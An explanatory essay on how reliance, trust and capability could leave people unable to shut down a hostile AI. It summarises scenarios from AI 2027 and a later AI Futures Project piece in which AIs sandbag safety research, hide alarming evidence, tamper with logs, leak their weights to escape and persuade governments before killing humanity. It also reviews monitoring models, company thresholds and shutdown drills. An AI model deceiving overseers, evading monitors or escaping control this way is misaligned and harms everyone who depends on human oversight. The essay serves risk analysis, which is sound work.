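Suppose a finance ministry starts using a model to summarise reports. The summaries are good, so officials ask it for budget advice, and soon it exchanges messages every day with people who would help decide whether to shut it down. Its advice is usually right. After a year the ministry lets it approve routine payments, and the clerks who used to do this move to other jobs. Switching it off would now delay pensions. When somebody proposes an outside audit of the model, the minister asks the model whether the audit is worth the disruption, and the model could use its answer to argue against being audited.

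A harmless model and a patient hostile one could both go through all these steps, so the ministry's growing trust is little evidence of which one it has. The feedback can also run in reverse. If the model sent a month's pensions to the wrong accounts, the ministry might rehire its clerks and listen to the model less.

### A five-year example

Under the earlier rule, a shutdown that would avert a $100 trillion loss is worthwhile if officials' estimate of the risk exceeds the shutdown's cost divided by the loss. In this invented example, growing reliance raises that cost from $50 billion to $10 trillion over five years. Officials start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is hostile and would cause the disaster. They also think a hostile model would have a 27% chance of revealing itself in any one year, so they lower their estimate of the risk after each year without such a sign,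 even though the model itself does not change.

| Years since launch | Cost of a shutdown | Risk needed to justify it | Risk officials believe in | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion | 0.05% | 20% | Yes |
| 1 | $140 billion | 0.14% | 15% | Yes |
| 2 | $420 billion | 0.42% | 12% | Yes |
| 3 | $1.2 trillion | 1.2% | 9% | Yes |
| 4 | $3.5 trillion | 3.5% | 7% | Yes |
| **About 4½** | **$5.8 trillion** | **5.8%** | **5.8%** | **The lines cross** |
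| 5 | $10 trillion | 10% | 5% | No |

Either change alone would have left a shutdown worthwhile. If reliance had grown but officials had still believed the risk was 20%, their estimate would have exceeded the 10% needed to justify a shutdown in the fifth year. If their estimate had fallen to 5% but reliance had not grown, it would still have been a hundred times the risk needed to justify one.

The officials' 27% figure may be too high. If a hostile model had only a 5% chance of giving itself away each year, five quiet years should have lowered their estimate from 20% to about 16%, and a shutdown would still be worthwhile. A hostile model could therefore concentrate on convincing officials that their monitoring worked, without having to argue that its intentions were good.

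The point at which officials stopped being willing to act would come much earlier if they wanted a margin of safety against false alarms. If they required ten times the risk in the third column before acting, the lines would cross before the end of the third year.

An AI that crosses the lines is not necessarily takeover-capable. A model that can only approve payments has no realistic route to power. Suppose, though, that the model described here was always skilled enough to take over a society that left it running. Officials who suspected it in its first year would probably have shut it down, but by the fifth year they would probably leave it running.

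### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed scenario of this kind is the race ending of *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models help design their successors, from Agent-1 to Agent-5. Unlike the model in the five-year example, these AIs become far more skilled, but much of the plot still depends on who relies on them and whom they convince.

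In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the company OpenBrain is using an AI called Agent-3 for strategic advice by June 2027. Staff are sceptical at first but come to trust it as its short-term recommendations work out. In August, government and company officials agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. A month later, Agent-4 is running much of the company's daily business and its cybersecurity, so people might have to use the shutdown system against the AI in charge of the company's computer security.

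Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, and it gets caught. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve it and go back to Agent-3, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

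Humans could still have stopped Agent-4 at that point if just two committee members had changed their votes. The scenario does not show Agent-4 lobbying the committee. The members who vote to continue are worried about China, and their project depends entirely on Agent-4, so rivalry and reliance are enough to explain their votes.

Persuasion becomes more important in November, when Agent-4 produces Agent-5. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would alarm the committee, and it keeps that evidence from appearing while supplying plenty that is reassuring. This is fairly easy because the members have already decided that things are probably fine. China, now three months behind and frightened by the case that the AI is misaligned, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

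In the AI Futures Project's scenario, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to an AI called Agent-5 by December, and most people with access do so for hours every day. Losing it would soon feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to gain power through ordinary politics. The scenario describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

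Like the AI in the reluctant society, Agent-5 may already have been takeover-capable by then. If trying to shut it down had a 70% chance of working, but leaders had only a 10% chance of deciding to try in time, their chance of stopping Agent-5 would be 7%.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 no longer needs force in 2028 because it can rely on persuasion. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both countries create special zones where AI directs the building of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. The authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to replace them with a shared successor, which secretly serves the AIs' own goals. In mid-2030, more than two years after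 humans lost the ability to stop the AIs, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

The scenario does not assume that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. The AI Futures Project even thinks the story would work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible in November 2027, when the committee already wants to believe Agent-5. It is harder to accept for 2028, when Agent-5 wins over the generals by promising to deliver, within months, weapons that can resist anything China produces. The generals believe this promise because of what Agent-5 can do, and they would have less reason to believe it from a lobbyist.

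### What its authors later changed

Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, discussed its weaknesses in August 2026 on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He now thinks a close race is more likely than one company being well ahead. OpenAI seemed to be leading when he and his colleagues began writing in early 2024, and by the time the race looked closer, the plot was hard to change.

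A close race could weaken the feedback, because a government that distrusted one company's AI could switch to another and use it to watch for rogue systems. But the companies would be racing one another as well as China, which could make each of them even less willing to pause. Lifland also suspects that governments may trust one company's AI much more than the rest, so having three companies would help less.

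The original forecast also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. It assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. It did not account for discoveries getting harder once people have made the easy ones. Correcting this error is one of the main reasons the group's newer model predicts a later date for AI automating coding.

Lifland does not feel strongly about the two years between the point of no return and the killings. The AI waits to make sure it can survive without human workers, and because it loses little by waiting. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, since it would give up very little by keeping people alive.

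He still defends the decision to have Agent-4 stay inside the company. An escaped AI would have far fewer chips than the AIs it left behind, and people would unite against it if they noticed the escape. An AI that stays can take over the company's decisions, then the government's, without risking much. He thinks escaping makes the most sense for an AI that cannot pass its goals on to its successor and would lose its influence anyway.

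Larsen, a co-author, also expects AIs to wait more often than they attempt an early takeover. He attributes about a quarter of the risk of AI takeover to attempts made before AI surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. In the remaining cases, he expects AIs to lie low or to gain influence over their successors.

In *AI 2027*'s other ending, the company slows down and humans keep control. Kokotajlo and his coauthors tried to write a version in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find one that seemed politically realistic. He has since admitted that the published version is flawed because Agent-4 lets people shut it down without resisting.

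### Several AIs competing

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a scenario in which the race is close and Agent-4 does fight back. Three American companies are within a month of one another. One of them releases a model that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Public anger leads to closer oversight before anyone suspects Agent-4. One reader doubted this part, expecting people to forget four deaths within days.

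When a memo about Agent-4's misalignment leaks, the government has Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, examine each other. Elara-3 is honest and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's logs, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, which he can do because Elara-3 is available as a replacement.

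Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal its weights. It forms an alliance with China's leading model, escapes to computers around the world, and offers its services to governments that have no comparable AI. It tells them that the US shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and that they can shut it down whenever they like. More than a dozen countries start using it for minor tasks. As international tension rises, many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. Reliance and trust are again reinforcing each other, in the places where doing without the AI would be most damaging.

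An AI that humans would probably defeat can still gain a great deal by threatening them. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, for example, put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so by their own estimate they are not takeover-capable, but they have enough weapons to make a war terrible. Elara-3 negotiates a deal that leaves Earth alone but gives the two hostile AIs three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and the White House accepts it.

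To enforce an arms-control treaty that accompanies the deal, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months. The economy suffers badly but survives, partly because only 13% of that computing power had been serving outside users. The rest had mostly been used for work such as AI research, which could stop without disrupting essential services such as hospitals. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and the treaty a bit too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs.

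### A model of uncooperative AI labour

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, published in 2026 by the research group EleutherAI, uses equations instead of a story. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour does things that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag, and tends to pass this behaviour on to the AIs it builds. Cooperative labour passes on good behaviour but also accidentally produces some uncooperative labour, an effect EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AIs build tools to catch and fix uncooperative behaviour, while uncooperative AIs work on evading those tools.

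The central estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Uncooperative labour starts at 5% of the total, because developers observe misbehaviour about 2.5% of the time and probably miss half of it.
- About 6% of what cooperative labour produces leaks into the uncooperative pool.
- Uncooperative labour reproduces itself as well as cooperative labour does.
- A unit of uncooperative labour contributes twice as much to evasion as a unit of cooperative labour contributes to monitoring.
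- The amount of human labour stays the same, so it matters less and less as AI labour grows.

The uncooperative share stops changing when new labour contains the same proportion of it as existing labour. Once human labour is negligible, this happens at about 25%:

(1 − 0.19) × (0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 0.96 ≈ 25%.

In the second bracket, 0.062 × 0.75 is leakage from the cooperative three-quarters, and 0.25 is the uncooperative quarter reproducing itself. People and cooperative AIs catch and fix about 19% of this total. Dividing by 0.96 accounts for the work that filters discard.

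The 25% figure is the share of AI labour that is uncooperative, not the chance of a takeover. Uncooperative labour includes much behaviour that falls short of adversarial misalignment, so an AI workforce could be a quarter uncooperative without having any realistic plan to seize power. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high-risk, but says that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that the model is less reliable above it. On the central path, AI development crosses the threshold roughly 1.4 years after AI labour contributes as much as human labour. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain assumptions, 35% of the simulated futures ended well.

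The assumption most likely to make the estimate too high is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explanation of the model, acknowledges that uncooperative AI cannot yet sustain itself without human help, and says the most important thing to understand is what would happen if that limit disappeared. Developers could also keep the share below 10% by tripling monitoring effort relative to AI development as a whole.

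The model captures one kind of reliance very well. People need cooperative AI to oversee other AI, so as the uncooperative share grows, they have less help in reducing it. But the model leaves out persuasion and politics, and assumes that policy stays the same whatever people observe. In reality, a visible rise in misbehaviour could lead governments to spend far more on safety, or AI advisers could convince them that the rise was harmless.

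EleutherAI finds no single moment at which humans hand over control, whereas *AI 2027* has a sudden change from a merely misaligned Agent-3 to a hostile Agent-4. In the model, such a change would usually cause a jump in observed misbehaviour, because newly uncooperative AIs need time to learn how to hide their misbehaviour. Gradual change is harder to spot. For every simulated future that went well, there was a bad one in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the level in the good one. The officials in the five-year example should therefore have been less reassured by their quiet years.

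### Beating people who are alert and independent

An AI could also become takeover-capable through raw capability. Suppose a country keeps trained staff for every essential service, excludes AI from its emergency councils, and orders a complete shutdown within an hour of the first warning. An AI might still win if it could hide copies that nobody could find, or make a biological weapon before the shutdown took effect. With invented figures for noticing, deciding, carrying out the shutdown and the shutdown being sufficient, the chance of stopping it might be

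0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 4%.

In the finance ministry's case, the second figure would have been the low one, because officials would not decide in time. Keeping spare clerks and rehearsing a shutdown could raise that figure a lot. Neither measure would do much against an AI that could survive anything people did, so a country would need much better physical defences or would have to avoid building such an AI.

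An AI that could win openly might still prefer to be patient. Lifland's argument for staying inside the company also applies here, since quietly gaining people's trust and permission is less likely to fail than acting openly.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades, with people in control throughout. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious.

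Evidence from workplaces partly supports them. Few US employees use AI every day, even though its abilities have grown very quickly. But the feedback does not depend on everyone adopting AI. In *AI 2027*, the decisive users are one company and then a small number of powerful people.

Slow adoption would give officials more time in the five-year example, though less than you might expect. If the cost of a shutdown took 20 years to reach $10 trillion instead of five, and officials became reassured at the same rate, then after nearly 11 years their estimate of the risk would no longer justify a shutdown. A risk of only about 0.9% would be enough to justify one at that point, but ten years without bad news would have lowered their estimate to the same level. Officials would need to use the extra time to test their monitoring, rather than treat the absence of bad news as proof that it worked.

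Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can build control into AI systems. Engineers already restrict software's permissions, monitor it, and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. Companies have a commercial reason to do the same with AI, because customers will not pay for a system that behaves unpredictably. An AI would also have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. This should catch clumsy or unreliable systems, but it is weaker protection against a hostile AI that behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem to manage during development and after release. The attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated suggests that even leading companies do not yet manage such problems reliably.

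*AI as Normal Technology* disagrees with *AI 2027* most basically about power. It defines power as the ability to change one's environment, and argues that humans became powerful through technology and institutions more than through intelligence. A very intelligent AI without money, equipment or legal authority could therefore be quite weak, and people can decide how much of each to give it. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would become takeover-capable on the day it surpassed human experts. It is less reassuring about the ministry's model, because people had good reasons to give that model more power each year.

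They predicted that AI would not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's victory over champion debaters does not refute this, since people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The quiz experiment comes closer to refuting it, because people lost money by following Claude's misleading advice, but the people Claude outperformed were not trained persuaders and the sums were small.

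In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became much more capable, and that AI able to do nearly everything humans can would not be normal if it arrived soon. Both sides considered alignment unsolved and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company.

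The two groups agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. In the finance ministry, this would mean letting the model summarise reports but not approve payments, and keeping the clerks. This limit would be difficult to maintain because each step from summaries to advice to payments saves money, and no single step looks like handing over an important decision.

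## Judging whether an AI has crossed the line

Nobody can test directly whether an AI is takeover-capable. A direct test would require a real takeover attempt, in which a hostile AI used all its skills and access against people who had no special warning. If the attempt succeeded, people would learn the result too late to act on it. If it failed, that wouldn't prove that people could reliably stop the AI, because they might have stopped it even if their chance of doing so was only 10%.

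A staged takeover attempt inside a sealed copy of a company's network is safer than a real one, but it leaves out real ministers, hospitals and voters. Building a hostile version of the best available model just to watch it would be reckless. Dam engineers have a similar problem because they can't create a once-in-10,000-years flood, so they test the concrete, inspect the gates and calculate how much water could come down the valley. But an AI, unlike water, might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

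That leaves indirect evidence about the four steps in stopping an AI: noticing the threat, deciding in time, carrying out the decision, and using a measure that is sufficient. Most existing evidence is about the AI's skills.

### Company thresholds

AI companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each one calls for. The threshold closest to takeover-capable AI is probably "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceptively. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

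Because this threshold depends partly on how much people rely on a model and what it can access, a model could cross it without becoming more skilled. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about its own safety. The threshold is much lower than takeover-capability, since the sabotage only has to be plausible and people might still be able to stop the model. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses it make a strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to do this itself but does not guarantee that it will.

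Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. This measures how quickly the next models will arrive, which affects how long people have to prepare for them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also reduce the risks during development. These levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, the Critical level includes producing a new generation of models in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company working at three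 times its old speed would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

OpenAI put the abilities that matter most in a shutdown into a separate group of "research" categories. These include a model's ability to conceal what it can do, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The old Critical level for persuasion, quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework in May to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

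The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the first level, a model understands its situation well enough and is stealthy enough that, without extra precautions, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At the second level, the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's output. The second level roughly covers whether people would notice a hostile AI, but not whether they would then act.

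TakeOverBench, a website run by PauseAI and another campaign group, collects results from existing tests to track eight dangerous capabilities: cyberattacks, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. It combines these into four takeover scenarios. Takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven of the capabilities, while takeover through self-improvement requires only AI development.

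The site is useful for following trends, but its percentages do not measure how close a takeover is. In January 2026 its maintainers raised the task length needed for a full score on long tasks from 8 hours of human expert work to 40. The score of a model that could handle four-hour tasks fell from 50% to 10%, although the model had not changed. The maintainers also warn that some scores may not reflect the danger they are meant to track. The site scores only the AI's capabilities, eight in all, so the score would not change if people in a country forgot how to run its hospitals without AI.

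### Measuring the human side

Measures of whether people could stop an AI are much scarcer. Four of them would be fairly cheap to collect.

| Sign | How to measure it | Steps it informs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke a model everywhere | Hours from the order until the last known copy stops, including copies inside the company | Carry out | About seven hours to end public access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
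| Shutdown drills | Share of unannounced drills in which people decide and act before a deadline | Decide, carry out | RAND's four exercises, which were discussions and switched nothing off |
| Substitutes | Share of hospitals, banks and utilities that could work for a month without the model | Decide | Surveys of who uses AI, which rarely cover what users would do without it |
| Independent deciders | Share of the people deciding whose advice and evidence do not come from the suspect model | Notice, decide | Anthropic's rules on outside reviewers, which cover money and personal ties |

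Nobody seems to publish any of these four figures regularly. Companies may measure some of them privately, and OpenAI presumably knows how often its staff meet their 30-minute limit for investigating suspicious agents.

The time to revoke a model should be measured until the last copy stops, because an average can hide a copy that is still running. If 999 of 1,000 groups of machines stop within ten minutes and one runs for three weeks, the average is only about 40 minutes. Even the time until the last known copy stops leaves out stolen copies that nobody knows about. The seven hours in June 2026 are also a best case, since the models did not resist.

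A few drills could show that an AI is probably not takeover-capable. If people had at most a 10% chance of stopping it, they would win two independent drills in a row no more than 1% of the time. Showing that people were safe would take far more drills. They would need about 300 wins in a row to be 95% confident that their chance of stopping the AI was at least 99%.

Realism is a bigger problem for these exercises than sample size. Human experts playing the AI might be much less inventive than the AI would be. Testers could instead tell the model to resist a shutdown inside a simulated company, but a hostile model might deliberately underperform. Players also know that nobody will lose a job or an election because of a drill. A ministry could make the exercise more realistic by switching off its AI for one unannounced day every few months, which would also show whether its substitutes for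 the AI worked.

Independence is harder to quantify. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. An outside reviewer must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic has no similar rule for reviewers who rely on its models to read the evidence, although it warns that highly capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence used to assess them.

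### Where things stood in late 2026

METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

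The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

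A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how the company works. Progress depends on both the computing power used for training and better methods. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which each improves threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the rest:

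81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³.

Researchers must therefore make three years' worth of discoveries in one. Working three times as fast is not enough, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the speed of discovery depends equally on labour and experiments. If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the speed of discovery takes about 3² = 9 times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI must now be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

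The amount a model speeds up a company's research is also a rough measure of how much the company relies on it. A company that withdrew its best model from its own researchers would lose much of that speed while its rivals kept theirs. The chief executive who would have to order the withdrawal therefore has a strong reason to hope the evidence against the model is wrong.

Anthropic was slower than some outsiders to conclude that it had crossed its own threshold for automated research. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from mid-July were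 already past their early warning threshold, but METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Crossing a research threshold is a reason to check urgently whether people could still stop the models, but it isn't evidence that they couldn't.

Some employees are more worried. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies doubted their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. The companies had found some of these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

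These doubts do not show that the models are takeover-capable, because a model can be too dangerous to give to millions of strangers while a few engineers can still switch it off. Keeping a model inside the company limits the number of copies and of outsiders who depend on it. But it also leaves fewer outsiders able to notice if something goes wrong, and the company may come to depend on the model more than anyone else.

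### What a short delay buys

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would delay the arrival of "dangerous capabilities" by only two to three days. He uses more precise milestones to assess the waiting periods Amodei has proposed, during which a company could not use a new model to improve future ones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which could fully automate AI research. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

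Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model to delay the AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. He expects the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying to delay the AI researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four, if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to make a similar estimate for superintelligence, and finds that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

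None of these figures estimates when AI will become takeover-capable. Amodei's main reasons for delaying training, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If better security prevents a theft, the delay could make a hostile model much easier to stop, even though the model gains its skills only three days later. An estimate of that effect would be more useful than the two-to-three-day figure, but nobody has published one.

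In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, put the chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 at 60%. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, and it should arrive before TED-AI. The project's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down would not prove them wrong.

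TED-AI could arrive before or after takeover-capable AI. A TED-AI isolated like the AI in the earlier example might be quite easy to stop. An AI that surpassed experts only at hacking, planning and persuasion would not be a TED-AI, but a society that relied on it heavily might be unable to stop it. The forecast dates are therefore a reasonable guide to when governments should have finished preparing, but not to when people will lose the ability to switch AI off.

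### Choosing where to stop

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes pausing AI development at TED-AI. Pausing there would let people use AI for nearly all intellectual work, including research on how to align its successors. In the plan's scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

It would also mean living for years with AIs that might be takeover-capable. Pausing at that point would be too late to prevent the early takeover attempts that Larsen, one of the plan's authors, thinks account for part of the risk. During the pause, people would have to keep their substitutes and shutdown drills in good order, even though having an extremely useful AI would tempt them to neglect both.

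Researchers at MIRI want to stop earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the US and China that would halt progress before AI could automate AI research. Their limits are based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model
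- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring
- below 10²², developers need no permission

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models.

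Inspectors can check the limits without judging what an AI is capable of or trusting its answers. They would track advanced chips and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. But the limits become a less reliable guide to danger as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one trained with 27 times as many today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to inspect than chips.

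Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that the agreement would mean giving up some beneficial AI. Lifland and colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate either this agreement or Plan A. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

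### Is the line too vague to bind anyone?

Companies already struggle with simpler thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. In April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" did not mean doubling researchers' productivity. The two readings differ about fivefold, based on Cotra's figures.

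*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, criticizes OpenAI for not defining the "superhuman research-scientist" in its Critical threshold or the safeguards it would need once a model reached that threshold. It also notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. A threshold that depends on how ministers would behave in an emergency is even vaguer.

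Shifting the burden of proof to the developer is one way to make a vague line useful. OpenAI has done this for cyberattacks, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities instead of waiting until it was sure of them. A regulator could similarly treat a widely used model as takeover-capable until its developer showed, through revocation times and drills, that people could probably stop it. Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day, but judges are independent of the defendant. If a company's own chief executive decides whether its AI has crossed the line, the line will probably not bind the company when it matters most.

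### Does a threshold invite people to wait too long?

Defining a line can look like permission to go right up to it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He thinks Amodei's proposals amount to slowing to 85 km/h, when the only sensible thing to do is stop.

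Slow reporting also makes it harder to judge whether an AI has crossed the line. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each one describes its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one could be seven months out of date. If AI progress doubled in speed, those seven months would contain 14 months of progress at the old pace. The company must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a new internal model is significantly riskier, but this helps only if the company recognises the risk.

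People could work backwards from the line to decide how early to act. Suppose, using invented figures, that test results are three months old, governments need two months to agree, and hospitals need a year to train staff who can work without AI. People would then have to start at least 17 months before they expected AI to become takeover-capable. If their forecast could be wrong by two years, 17 months would not be enough, and Häggström's advice to stop now looks much better.

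His comparison assumes that the edge stays where it is. But takeover-capability depends partly on society, so training staff and securing model weights would move the edge further away, while letting hospital staff forget how to work without AI would bring it closer. This is a good reason to start the preparations immediately, whatever people decide about the pace of AI development.

### Could anything refute it?

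If ten years pass without a takeover, someone who believes that today's AIs are takeover-capable can say that the AIs were harmless or are still waiting. A sceptic may fairly ask what evidence would count against the belief.

The absence of a takeover is weak evidence that an AI has not crossed the line, because the definition concerns what people could do if the AI were hostile. Claims about the separate steps in stopping it are easier to refute. If officials in an unannounced drill ordered a shutdown within a day, that would count against the claim that they would argue for a month first. Inspectors could disprove the claim that a company can revoke its model everywhere within an hour by finding a copy still running the next morning.

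The hardest claim to refute is that an AI is hiding some of its abilities. Someone who believes this could dismiss every successful drill by saying the real AI would have been cleverer, and her belief would then no longer depend on evidence. To avoid this, both sides could write down their predictions before a drill and agree on what would change their minds. For example, the believer might agree to lower her estimate if a team of experts with full use of the model fails five times in a row to keep a hidden copy running for a month.
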